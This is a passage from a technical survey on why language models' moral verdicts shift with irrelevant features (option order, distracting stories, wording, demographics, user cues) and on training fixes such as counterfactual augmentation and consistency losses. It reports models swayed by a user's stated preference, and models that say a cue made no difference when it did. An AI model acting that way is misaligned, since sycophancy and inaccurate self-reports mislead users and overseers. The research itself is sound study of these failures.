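Order is an irrelevant feature too, though, so researchers should report its effect before averaging it away. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the options changed a model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs built from ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, before any further training. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that averages can mislead. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of short stories about moral violations and asked which was worse. They then tried to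 derive a ranking of moral values, such as loyalty and fairness, at each of six levels of severity. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, listing the stories in the opposite order either produced a different ranking or failed to produce one in a different way. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. After the researchers averaged over orders and severities, four of the five models appeared to share almost the same sensible ranking, but for three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings that went into it.

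Every figure also needs a confidence interval, calculated with the dilemma as the unit. Suppose there are 100 dilemmas with 50 pairs of runs each, and a smell reverses the verdict in the same 8 dilemmas every time. The flip rate is 8% over 5,000 pairs, and a formula that treats the pairs as independent gives a margin of error of 0.8 points. That margin is too small because there are only 100 dilemmas, and another 100 might easily include 4 or 12 whose verdicts the smell reverses. A bootstrap clustered by dilemma accounts for this variation. The researcher draws 100 dilemmas at random from the set, with repeats allowed, keeps all the runs of each, and recalculates the flip rate. Doing this thousands of times and taking the middle 95% of the results gives a margin of about 5 points.

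Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, follows this practice in a study that collected 1.35 million answers about only 20 dilemmas. The main analysis uses 18 of them, so its intervals treat the sample size as 18. Even these intervals were slightly too narrow. In a simulation, 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time. Distractors are also a sample, so a claim about bad moods in general that is based on ten unpleasant stories requires resampling the stories too.

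### Unrelated stories and images

Shaw and colleagues (2026) tested their unrelated stories mainly on Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1, all released in 2024 or 2025. The first three are small, with 3 to 4 billion weights. On 680 ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide, the stories changed the probability of an action by 10.20 to 20.89 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the story's mood.

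The other 687 scenarios have a clearly preferable action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. Shifts there were generally smaller, with one large exception. Unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the rule-following action by 29.69 points. In every model, rule-following was at most about 9 points lower after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones. This suggests that at least 20 of Llama's 30 points came from putting any story before the scenario, so training it only on foul smells would address the smaller part of the problem.

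Mood had a much clearer effect when the models judged other people. On 500 everyday situations from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgments, unpleasant stories raised Gemma-3-4B's probability of answering "wrong" by 48.45 points compared with no story and by 53.07 points compared with a neutral one. Ignoring direction, the largest average shift in this experiment was 48.49 points. Gemma's net shift was almost as large, so nearly all of its shifts must have gone in the same direction. On 250 longer posts from r/AmItheAsshole, the average shift reached 28.16 points ignoring direction, but the direction differed between models. Images had weaker effects, between 6.69 and 17.30 points on the ambiguous scenarios.

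As an alternative to training, Shaw and colleagues told models to ignore irrelevant context. This did not reliably help, and it made the effects larger for Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Using a larger model didn't reliably help either, since some larger models were more sensitive than smaller ones from the same family. However, GPT-4.1 consistently showed smaller effects than the three small models, and the researchers say it is unclear how well their results carry over to more powerful systems.

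### Wording, point of view and answer format

Small edits to a dilemma change verdicts much less than retelling it from another point of view. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested both on their 2,939 Reddit posts from early 2025, using four models from 2024 and 2025 and collecting 129,156 judgments of altered posts. They compared the verdict on each altered post with the most common verdict from three runs of the original. They also varied the answer protocol (the instructions for how to answer) without changing the post. The table shows the flip rates.

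| Model | Surface edits | Changed point of view | Noise floor | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved to system prompt | Free-form answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
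| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits, such as changing the weather or removing a minor sentence, is within the noise floor of 4 to 13%. This probably understates the effect. Their noise floor is the share of posts on which three runs of the original did not all agree, whereas the flip rate compares one run with the majority of three. With two possible labels, a single run would differ from that majority by chance only one to two thirds as often as three runs would fail to agree. A comparable floor would then be about 3 to 5.5%, which leaves 2 to 5 points for the edits. One hint of the mismatch is that two of the models in the table have flip rates below their own noise floors.

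The choice of floor hardly matters for point of view. Retelling the post in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and a first-person version without the forum's jargon changed 21.3%. Some of these flips may be reasonable responses to details that changed with the voice. Across all the edits, 58% of flips reversed whether the narrator was at fault, so most flips would have mattered to someone asking for advice.

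Changing the protocol had the largest effects. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5%. When the models gave advice without a list of labels, 55% of verdicts differed. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases under the standard protocol, but in only 9.2% of free-form answers.

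The comparison with the edits is not quite fair, though. The protocol tests used 100 original posts, divided equally among four verdict categories, while more than half of the verdicts in the full set blame the other party, which is the most stable verdict. The protocol sample therefore had a larger share of fragile cases. Another model also sorted the free-form answers into categories, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66% of the time, so some of the 55% is probably sorting error. Even so, GPT-4.1 flipped 39% of its verdicts when only the place of the instructions changed, which is a serious failure of invariance.

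### Negated questions and yes-or-no answers

A model should judge an action the same way whether the question proposes doing it or not doing it. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested this on 16 models with 14 dilemmas and 30 answers per wording. In one dilemma, a repairman could rob a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with the second statement as endorsing the robbery.

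By this count, four small open models endorsed the proposed actions 24% of the time under the positive wording and 77% under the negative wording. Endorsement rose from 25% to 34% among eight commercial models from American companies and fell from 37% to 21% among four Chinese models. Averaging over the groups can hide such opposite shifts. In a military dilemma, the American models' endorsement rose from 50% to 88% under the negative wording, while the Chinese models' fell from 48% to 25%.

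These rates exaggerate how often the models endorse the actions. Two people read 198 of the answers and found that 39 of the 102 counted as endorsements did not endorse the action. In 25 of those 39, the model's written reasoning opposed it. Many small models had apparently mixed up "agree" and "disagree". That error makes the recorded verdict wrong, but it is not evidence that the model's moral view has changed.

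Elkins and Chun summarise each model by the gap between its highest and lowest endorsement rates over four wordings. Like the average size of shift, this gap is never negative, so noise inflates it. To correct for this, they simulate how large the gap would be if wording had no effect and subtract that from the observed gap. The correction reduces the gap from 0.18 to 0.07 for Gemini 3 Flash, but only from 0.86 to 0.81 for Phi-4-mini. Two of the four wordings also introduce a goal ("save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store"), so the gap measures more than the effect of negation.

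In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) found contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons between answers to reframed scenarios. They tested three open models on a handful of prompts. Their reframings were only loosely matched, since they deliberately introduced slightly different moral tensions. Contradictory answers may therefore be responses to different questions.

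Huang tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, between June and August 2026. A model with a settled view of a dilemma should swap "yes" for "no" when the question changes from "Do you APPROVE" to "Do you OPPOSE". If it doesn't, the cause could be a bias toward the word "yes" or "no", or toward the option printed first or last. Huang varied the question and the printed order independently to separate these two causes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the probability of endorsing an action was 91 percentage points lower when endorsing it required a "yes" than when it required a "no". The word accounted for 70 of those points and the printed position for 21. This was the largest such effect in the study, though its exact size is uncertain because Huang could not decode about a fifth of this model's answers.

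Newer models also had the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed almost no difference on this test, but when the letters A and B stood for "yes" and "no", it leaned toward the affirmative verdict by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. This finding is fragile, because when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb, the lean fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer clearly different from zero. After a correction for the large number of comparisons, 20 of the 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting still showed some effect of answer format.

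These effects were largest on dilemmas where the model was close to undecided and vanished where it strongly favored one answer, so a test set full of easy cases will make almost any model look invariant. Gemini 3 Flash's average effect in Huang's study was near zero partly because only three of the dilemmas were close calls for it. The analysis suggests that the model did have preferences for "no" and for the first option, but that the easier dilemmas hid them.

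Huang also tested the models without a fixed answer format. The models described in their own words what they would do, and two other models classified each decision. Both classifiers identified a clear commitment in 97.5% of cases, and they agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. Classifying answers was much easier than in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, presumably because there were two courses of action to distinguish instead of five categories of blame.

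### Demographic details and cues that favour one side

Changing the gender of a victim can move some models' moral ratings across most of the scale. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it is acceptable to torture or abuse a man or a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7. In May 2026, GPT-5.5's average rating for torture was 1.22 when the victim was a woman and 5.44 when the victim was a man. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.00 for torture in both cases, but 1.48 for abusing a woman and 7.00 for abusing a man. Three models were perfectly invariant on this test but gave conflicting answers, which can't all be right: Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot answered 1 every time, and DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 7 every time.

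Each model answered each question up to 50 times, which makes its averages precise. But the experiment used only one scenario, with two kinds of violence, so it gives little idea of how often gender would change a verdict in ordinary dilemmas.

When a cue favours one side, researchers need to test it in both directions. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups to save from death. The groups differed in size and in one trait, such as age, wealth or handedness. The researchers ran each choice without a cue, with a cue for the first group ("I personally would prefer to save" its members), and with the same cue for the second group. They also adapted the method to BBQ, a test of social bias, and to DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral choices. The models were DeepSeek V3.2,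 Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235B.

The cues moved the choice rate by an average of 15.0 points on the life-saving task, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. When the researchers reran all the prompts without cues, the rates moved by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points, so sampling noise explains very little of the effect. The 95% intervals are fairly narrow (12.6 to 17.9 points on the life-saving task), although the life-saving interval comes from resampling just five demographic contrasts. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek chose one age group 47% of the time without a cue. Adding a sentence about what "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would do changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on the cue's direction.

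Flipping the direction of the cue showed that, in 44% of the life-saving conditions where a model had no detectable preference without a cue, the model was significantly easier to push one way than the other. Those models would have seemed impartial in an audit without cues. Some cues also backfired. On the same task, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects went against the cue, as when a model asked to favour older people saved more young ones. The models' written reasoning often mentions discrimination or fairness in these cases, so they may be overcorrecting for a request they consider biased. Asking the models doesn't settle whether they are, because in 78% of the backfiring trials that the researchers followed up, the model correctly identified the cue but said it had made no difference.

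For training, a backfire is as much a failure as a shift toward the user's preference. If the designers have decided that this preference is irrelevant, a model that reliably judges the opposite way is still failing, because its verdict depends on what the user prefers.

### What reasoning reduces and what it leaves

Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. This reduces the effect of some irrelevant features on their moral judgments but increases the effect of at least one.

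Reasoning most clearly reduces the effects of answer format. In Huang's tests, it shrank the 91-point effect for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 70 points, and the corresponding effects for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 by 31 and 28 points. At its maximum reasoning setting, Opus 5 showed only small effects of every kind. Maximum reasoning almost removed Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference for the option printed last, but barely changed its preference for one answer word. A low reasoning setting may do nothing because the model can skip the reasoning; Claude Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning in 99.1% of calls at its low setting. Elkins and Chun also found that Grok 4.1 was less sensitive to wording with reasoning (0.20) than without it (0.47), though the intervals for the two versions overlap.

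Evidence that reasoning makes moral judgments more consistent across demographic details and paraphrases is limited. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five models with reasoning on and off in April 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B). One test used ten sets of scenarios that differed only in details such as nationality or religion. Reasoning reduced the number of sets with inconsistent verdicts from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5. The number fell in three of the five models and rose in none, but a change of one or two sets in ten could easily be due to chance. On ten pairs of paraphrases, every model was consistent on at least nine in both modes, which left little room for improvement, and two models did slightly worse with reasoning on.

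Madur also found that switching reasoning on changed between 1% and 9% of the verdicts on 100 scenarios. Verdicts differed on up to 7 scenarios across three identical runs in the same mode, so most of these changes are hard to tell apart from noise. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen, and the results can't show whether Claude would have changed more verdicts if it had reasoned for longer.

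In experiments by Blandfort and colleagues, reasoning made models less sensitive to social pressure but more sensitive to examples in the prompt. It cut the influence of social pressure, such as a user's stated preference or an emotional appeal, by 65% on average on the life-saving task, but by only 5% to 26% on BBQ. When the prompt included three examples in which one group was always saved despite being smaller, reasoning more than tripled the examples' influence on both tasks. The written reasoning suggests that the models took the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they were supposed to work out and follow. In many tasks users want models to treat examples this way, which makes this sensitivity awkward to train away.

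Shaw and colleagues tested reasoning in one small model, Qwen3-4B, on clear-cut scenarios and a subset of the unrelated stories, and found that it did little to reduce the stories' effect. Reasoning also didn't stop the answer protocol from affecting verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave 1,200 original and altered posts to four reasoning models (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B), and 19.4% of the verdicts still flipped. Most of these models weren't in their main study, so the figure doesn't show how much reasoning helped. QwQ-32B, which often reconsidered its answer with phrases like "but wait", was the least stable of the four, with 22.9% of its verdicts flipping.

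## Training on altered copies of each dilemma

The simplest way to make a model's verdicts ignore smells is to also train it on copies of the training dilemmas with a smell added, each labeled with the correct verdict. This method, called augmentation, needs no new loss function. In the ladder story, where the label is "wrong", the ordinary loss pushes each version's logits in proportion to one minus the probability the model gives "wrong". That is 0.38 for the altered version and 0.20 for the clean one, so the probability of "wrong" on the altered version catches up.

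The model's answers to the two versions converge only because this loss pushes each toward the same label, without comparing them directly. If the label is simply "wrong", the probability of "wrong" approaches 1 for both versions. A designer who thinks 0.80 is about right for the clean story can set the target for both versions to 80% "wrong" and 20% "not wrong". The model's own answer to the clean version can also serve as the target.

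### Copies that keep the verdict and copies that change it

A label-keeping copy adds a distractor and leaves the morally relevant facts alone, so it has the same label as the original. A label-changing copy alters a relevant fact and has a new label. The ladder story needs both kinds:

| What the neighbour knew | Smell | Label |
|---|---|---|
| He did not know that the rung had broken | None | Wrong |
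| He did not know that the rung had broken | Rotting rubbish | Wrong |
| He already knew that the rung had broken | None | Not wrong |
| He already knew that the rung had broken | Rotting rubbish | Not wrong |

If the training set had only label-keeping copies, no added sentence would ever change a verdict, so a model could reach a low loss by ignoring every added sentence, including the one about the neighbour's knowledge. If it had only label-changing copies, every edit would reverse the verdict, and the model might learn to reverse it whenever a story contains something extra. Joshi and He (2021) make the same distinction in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, where label-keeping edits stop a model from being too sensitive and label-changing edits stop it from being too insensitive.

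*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested the combination on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers had another model improve or degrade an answer in one relevant respect, such as factual accuracy, and trained the reward model to prefer the better version. They also attached pairs of answers to an unrelated question, so neither answer was useful, and trained the reward model to score them equally. Every variant trained on some kind of tied pair was more robust than the one trained only on relevant changes. The questions were general, not moral dilemmas, but the reason for using both kinds of copy is the same.

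A model that has simply learned to contradict people would pass a test that checks only whether it rejects false claims. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), for example, tested whether models disagreed with incorrect sums, but not whether they agreed with correct ones.

### Human-written copies in 2019

The practice of paying people to write copies of a text that change its label goes back to *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019). Its models are now outdated, but later work still builds on its design. The researchers asked crowdworkers to edit about 2,500 film reviews, making positive reviews negative and negative ones positive, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Workers added sarcasm, swapped adjectives or changed a rating of 3 stars to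 8. The researchers inspected every edited review and rejected about 2%. Each revision took roughly five minutes and cost 65 cents.

They then trained several classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The table shows the accuracy of two of them, a Bi-LSTM (an older kind of neural network) and BERT (an early language model).

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original reviews | Bi-LSTM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
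|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400, half of them edited | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The last row is the fair comparison for the combined set, because it has the same number of reviews. Replacing half of the originals with edited copies lowered BERT's score on original reviews by 1.7 points and raised its score on edited ones by 9 points.

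Simpler classifiers in the study show why this works. In the original reviews, the word "romantic" tended to appear with praise and "horror" with criticism, and the classifiers relied on both. The editors left these words alone because they don't make a review positive or negative, so in the combined data each word appeared with both labels and stopped being predictive. Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, training on the combined set also improved BERT's accuracy on other kinds of review, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

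### Which weights the copies correct

Joshi and He use a linear model to explain both the benefit and a serious risk of training on altered copies. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Two features are enough to show the main point.

Let $y$ be 1 if the right verdict is "wrong" and −1 if it is "not wrong", with both equally common. Let $x_1$ measure how little the neighbour knew and $x_2$ how bad the surroundings smelled. Suppose that the writers of the training stories happened to set most misdeeds in smelly places, so that each feature equals $y$ plus independent random noise with a variance of 1. The weights that minimise the squared error of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ then satisfy

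$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\w_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix contains the average products of the features with each other, and the right-hand side contains their average products with the label. The solution is $w_1 = w_2 = 1/3$, so the model gives the smell as much weight as the neighbour's knowledge.

Now add a label-changing copy of every story. The editor reverses what the neighbour knew, which shifts $x_1$ by $-2y$, and leaves the smell as it was. Among the copies, bad smells go with "not wrong", which cancels the pattern in the originals:

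$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\w_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights become 1/2 and 0. The model now ignores the smell, although nobody edited it or even listed it as irrelevant.

The risk appears if $x_2$ measures something relevant, such as how carelessly Maya treated the ladder. The equations stay the same, so carelessness also gets a weight of 0. Least squares treats a feature that editors forgot to change the same way as one they left alone because it was irrelevant.

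The same calculation with all three features gives the weights below. The last column shows how often each model would reach the right verdict on new stories where smells are unrelated to wrongdoing.

| Training data | Knowledge | Carelessness | Smell | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 88% |
| Plus label-changing copies that edit only knowledge | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 84% |
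| Plus label-changing copies that edit knowledge and carelessness | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 92% |
| Plus label-keeping copies that reverse only the smell | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 92% |

Incomplete editing is worse here than no editing, and Joshi and He prove that this can also happen in their more general model. The methods in the last two rows produce the same weights, but designers need to know different things to use them. If editors vary every relevant feature, label-changing copies stop the model from relying on irrelevant features, including ones nobody thought of. Label-keeping copies leave the relevant weights in balance, but they stop the model from relying only on the irrelevant features that somebody varied.

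Because language models are not linear, Joshi and He also ran experiments with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model trained on copies in which inserted words changed the correct label scored 79.3% on new copies of the same kind. It did worse than a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples when the copies were edited in other ways, scoring 67.8% against 75.2% on copies with replaced words and 55.0% against 69.3% on copies with a changed negation. This disadvantage largely disappeared when the training set was bigger and only 10% of it was edited copies.

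The label-changing copies of moral dilemmas therefore shouldn't all change what somebody knew. Some should change what a person intended, promised, consented to or caused, and the training set should also include plenty of unedited dilemmas. Using several writers may also help. When two of Kaushik and colleagues' workers edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average.

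### Copies written for the likeliest context

Even a careful writer can miss cases by reading each text only in its most probable way. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) calls a person or program that does this a context-guessing machine. In the paper's example, a classifier judges whether a product review is helpful, and whether the reviewer liked the product should make no difference. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward, writing positively about products they like and negatively about products they dislike. The rest are sarcastic, writing positively about products they dislike and neutrally about products they like.

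Suppose an editor has to rewrite a positive review as its writer would have phrased it with the opposite opinion. The editor assumes the reviewer is sincere, which is right 90% of the time, and writes a negative version. But if the reviewer was being sarcastic, the opposite opinion would have produced a neutral review. Training on the editor's copies makes the model's predictions for positive and negative reviews more similar but doesn't constrain its prediction for a neutral one. (Neutral reviews in the training data would solve this particular problem, since only sarcastic reviewers write them and their rewritten versions would be positive.) Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing the most likely context, as the editor does, never imposes more invariance than considering every context, and that in general it imposes less.

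The same thing can happen with a user's opinion of Maya. Suppose the user ends the story with "Maya is such a considerate neighbour". A writer who takes this as sincere will write a disapproving copy that ends with "Maya is such an inconsiderate neighbour". But if the comment is sarcastic, the opposite opinion might be "I don't see a problem with what she did". If no copy contains such mild approval, the trained model's verdict could still shift when a user expresses it.

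Mouli and colleagues' remedy is to draw the context at random, in proportion to how likely it is given the text, or to cover all the likely contexts deliberately. Designers can do either with human writers by giving them a suggested context with each story. Deliberate coverage is safer when each dilemma has few copies, because in about a third of the dilemmas, ten random draws would miss a context that is 10% likely.

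### Building the training set

Designers with limited resources should add more kinds of edit before they add more copies of each kind. When Joshi and He added one kind of edit at a time while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples, accuracy on a different dataset rose. The training program needn't use every combination of dilemma and distractor, because it can draw a new distractor for each dilemma on each pass through the data. For a sense of scale, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) fine-tuned preference models on 750 rewritten examples for a bias such as a liking for jargon, plus 250 ordinary ones. Designers must also decide whether to put copies of one dilemma in the same training batch, and *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) compares several such schedules with added losses.

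Each dilemma should get the same number of copies, or the proportions of the labels will change. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025), one method of generating copies produced about 26 for every post labeled "inappropriate" but only about 15 for every post labeled "appropriate".

Balanced assignment of distractors is better than random assignment in a small set. If a coin toss decides whether each of 100 dilemmas labeled "wrong" and 100 labeled "not wrong" gets a smell, the shares of smelly stories in the two groups will typically differ by about 7 percentage points, and a model can learn that difference. Giving every dilemma both a clean and a smelly version removes it. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) used a fully balanced design to test models, with 27 combinations of gender and pronoun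 for each of 550 sentences, and a training set could be built the same way.

Designers should balance only the features they have judged irrelevant, since balancing a word like "lied" would discard evidence that the model ought to use. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that correlation with the label is neither necessary nor sufficient for relevance. If reviewers happen to love pizza, the word "pizza" predicts praise, although replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change what a reviewer thought of the meal. If negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews, the word "not" predicts nothing by itself, yet inserting it can reverse a review's meaning.

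Existing models may already rely on irrelevant cues when they assign blame. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of sycophancy, found that models were significantly more likely to recognise that the narrator of an r/AmItheAsshole post was at fault if the post contained "wife" or "girlfriend". Training on copies that swap "wife" and "husband" but keep the original label would target that pattern directly, although the study also suggests that further fine-tuning alone may not be enough to improve such decisions.

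Editing can also create new cues. BERT correctly classified Kaushik and colleagues' reviews as edited or original 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In the sentence data that Joshi and He used, editors often produced a contradiction by adding a word like "not", which strengthened an existing link between negation and the contradiction label. On a test designed to expose reliance on negation, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%. Someone writing copies of the ladder story could make the same mistake by adding a sentence only when the verdict changes. The versions in the first table avoid this because they all have a sentence about what the neighbour knew, and the smell appears equally often with each label. Across the whole set, some copies should also change the label from "not wrong" to "wrong".

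A useful check is to train a small classifier on the added text alone. If it can predict the verdict better than chance, so can the language model. Kaushik and colleagues ran a similar test on a task where the label depends on two sentences. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 60% of the time after training on original data, and 44% after training on an equally large mix of original and edited data. Always choosing the most common label was right 35% of the time.

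### Who supplies the labels

A label-keeping copy normally inherits the label of the clean version, but someone still has to check that the facts haven't changed. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral, medical and legal dilemmas to emphasise different values, and a language model rated the rewrites highly for preserving the facts. But one rewrite changed "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate". A reader might reasonably be more willing to censor the first, so this copy shouldn't inherit its label automatically.

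Label-changing copies need more checking, because the writer's intended verdict may not be the one the story supports. For their sentence task, Kaushik and colleagues had three other workers check each edited pair, and they discarded about 9% of the data. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues automated the check in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026). DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote an answer that should get the opposite label, and DeepSeek-R1 compared it with the original in both orders. The researchers kept the pair only if both comparisons supported the intended label. This catches errors caused by option order, but two models from the same company may well share moral blind spots, so people should still review a sample.

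*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) uses no human labels. It gives the model between 4 and 15 versions of a prompt and uses the model's most common answer as the label for all of them. This takes little effort and is reasonable for factual questions that the model usually gets right. On a moral dilemma, though, the most common answer shows only what the model tends to say. If most of the versions contain a distractor that pushes the model the same way, the distractor may have produced the most common answer.

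Designers must also choose which copies to discard, and two recent methods use the model's uncertainty in opposite ways. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and Liu (2026) drop gender-swapped texts when the model being trained is too uncertain about them, which they treat as a sign of poor quality. Srivastava and colleagues keep the pairs that a baseline model judges wrongly or with little confidence, because it has the most to learn from them. The second approach makes more sense for moral verdicts, provided that someone has checked the labels, because the model needs to train on the copies where the smell makes it wrong or unsure.

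### Results on social judgments

Shaw and colleagues measured the effect of their distractors but did not train on them, so the evidence for augmentation comes from related tasks. Zangooei and colleagues trained small judges, based on the model Qwen3-8B, to decide whether a text meets one of six criteria, including criminality. On a 100-point accuracy score that gives both labels equal weight, the untrained model scored 67.5 for criminality. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 89.4, and adding the label-changing pairs raised it to 91.3. Averaged over all six criteria, the pairs added 2.5 points. Some of the gain may come from the larger training set the pairs created, and the study measured accuracy rather than invariance.

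Bauer and colleagues measured invariance in a small Dutch model that classifies hate speech. They took 2,649 posts that mention a social group and used four methods to make copies that name a different group but keep the original label. Then they tested how much the model's output changed when they put different groups into short phrases, such as "hug" or "destroy" followed by the group's name. Training on the copies reduced the average change from 0.24 to between 0.10 and 0.16, depending on the method.

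That average hides a failure on toxic phrases. The change dropped from 0.36 to almost nothing for harmless phrases but rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32 for toxic ones, so whether the model recognised a threat depended more on the target than it had before training. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic copies caused the increase. One method took a Dutch idiom for discrediting someone, literally "to make someone black", and changed it to "to make someone white". The method with the smallest increase used only replacements that made the sentence at least as probable as the original, according to another language model, but it still produced ungrammatical Dutch. Anyone who trains on moral dilemmas should therefore report flip rates separately for stories whose correct verdict is "wrong" and those whose correct verdict is "not wrong".

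## Consistency losses on outputs and internal activations

Unlike augmentation, a consistency loss directly penalises differences between the model's outputs or internal states on the two versions of a dilemma. It needs no labels, so designers can use it on dilemmas where people disagree about the right verdict but agree that the smell is irrelevant.

### The general form

Designing such a loss takes three choices, according to a scheme that Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, adopt from Africa and Mani. The designers need a source of alterations (such as a list of smells to insert), a quantity that must agree between the versions (such as the probability of "wrong"), and a distance that measures how far apart the two values are. Write $s_\theta(x)$ for the quantity that a model with weights $\theta$ produces on prompt $x$, and $\theta_0$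 for the weights before training. The loss is then

$$L(\theta) = \text{average over pairs of } d\big(s_\theta(x'),\, s_{\theta_0}(x)\big)$$

The clean side uses the old weights, so it is a fixed target. Garg and colleagues' penalty allows both sides to change during training, but their loss also uses labels to keep the clean verdict stable. Without labels or a fixed target, a model could reduce the loss to zero by giving every story the same verdict.

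With an adapter, computing the fixed target doesn't require a second copy of the model. Gautam and colleagues switch the adapter off for the clean version and on for the altered one, so the same copy produces both values. This method assumes that the model's judgment on the clean version is sound. Where it isn't, training can entrench a bad judgment.

### Matching the verdict probabilities

The most direct quantity to match is the distribution over verdicts. A common distance for this is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $p$ and $q$ with their average $m$:

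$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{m(y)}$$

Suppose the clean version gives "wrong" and "not wrong" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a strong distractor changes them to 0.5 and 0.5. The average is (0.65, 0.35), and the two parts are

$$0.8 \ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.65} + 0.2 \ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.35} \approx 0.054, \qquad 0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.65} + 0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.35} \approx 0.047$$

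Half of their sum is about 0.051 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The smell in the ladder story, which lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.62, gives 0.020 nats. A 40% smaller shift thus gives a loss about 60% smaller, so the pairs with the largest shifts contribute disproportionately to the loss. The maximum loss for a pair is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, reached when the two versions receive opposite verdicts with certainty.

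Matching probabilities preserves the model's uncertainty, and it is simple when the verdict is a single letter immediately after the prompt. If the model reasons first, designers need a target for the whole answer.

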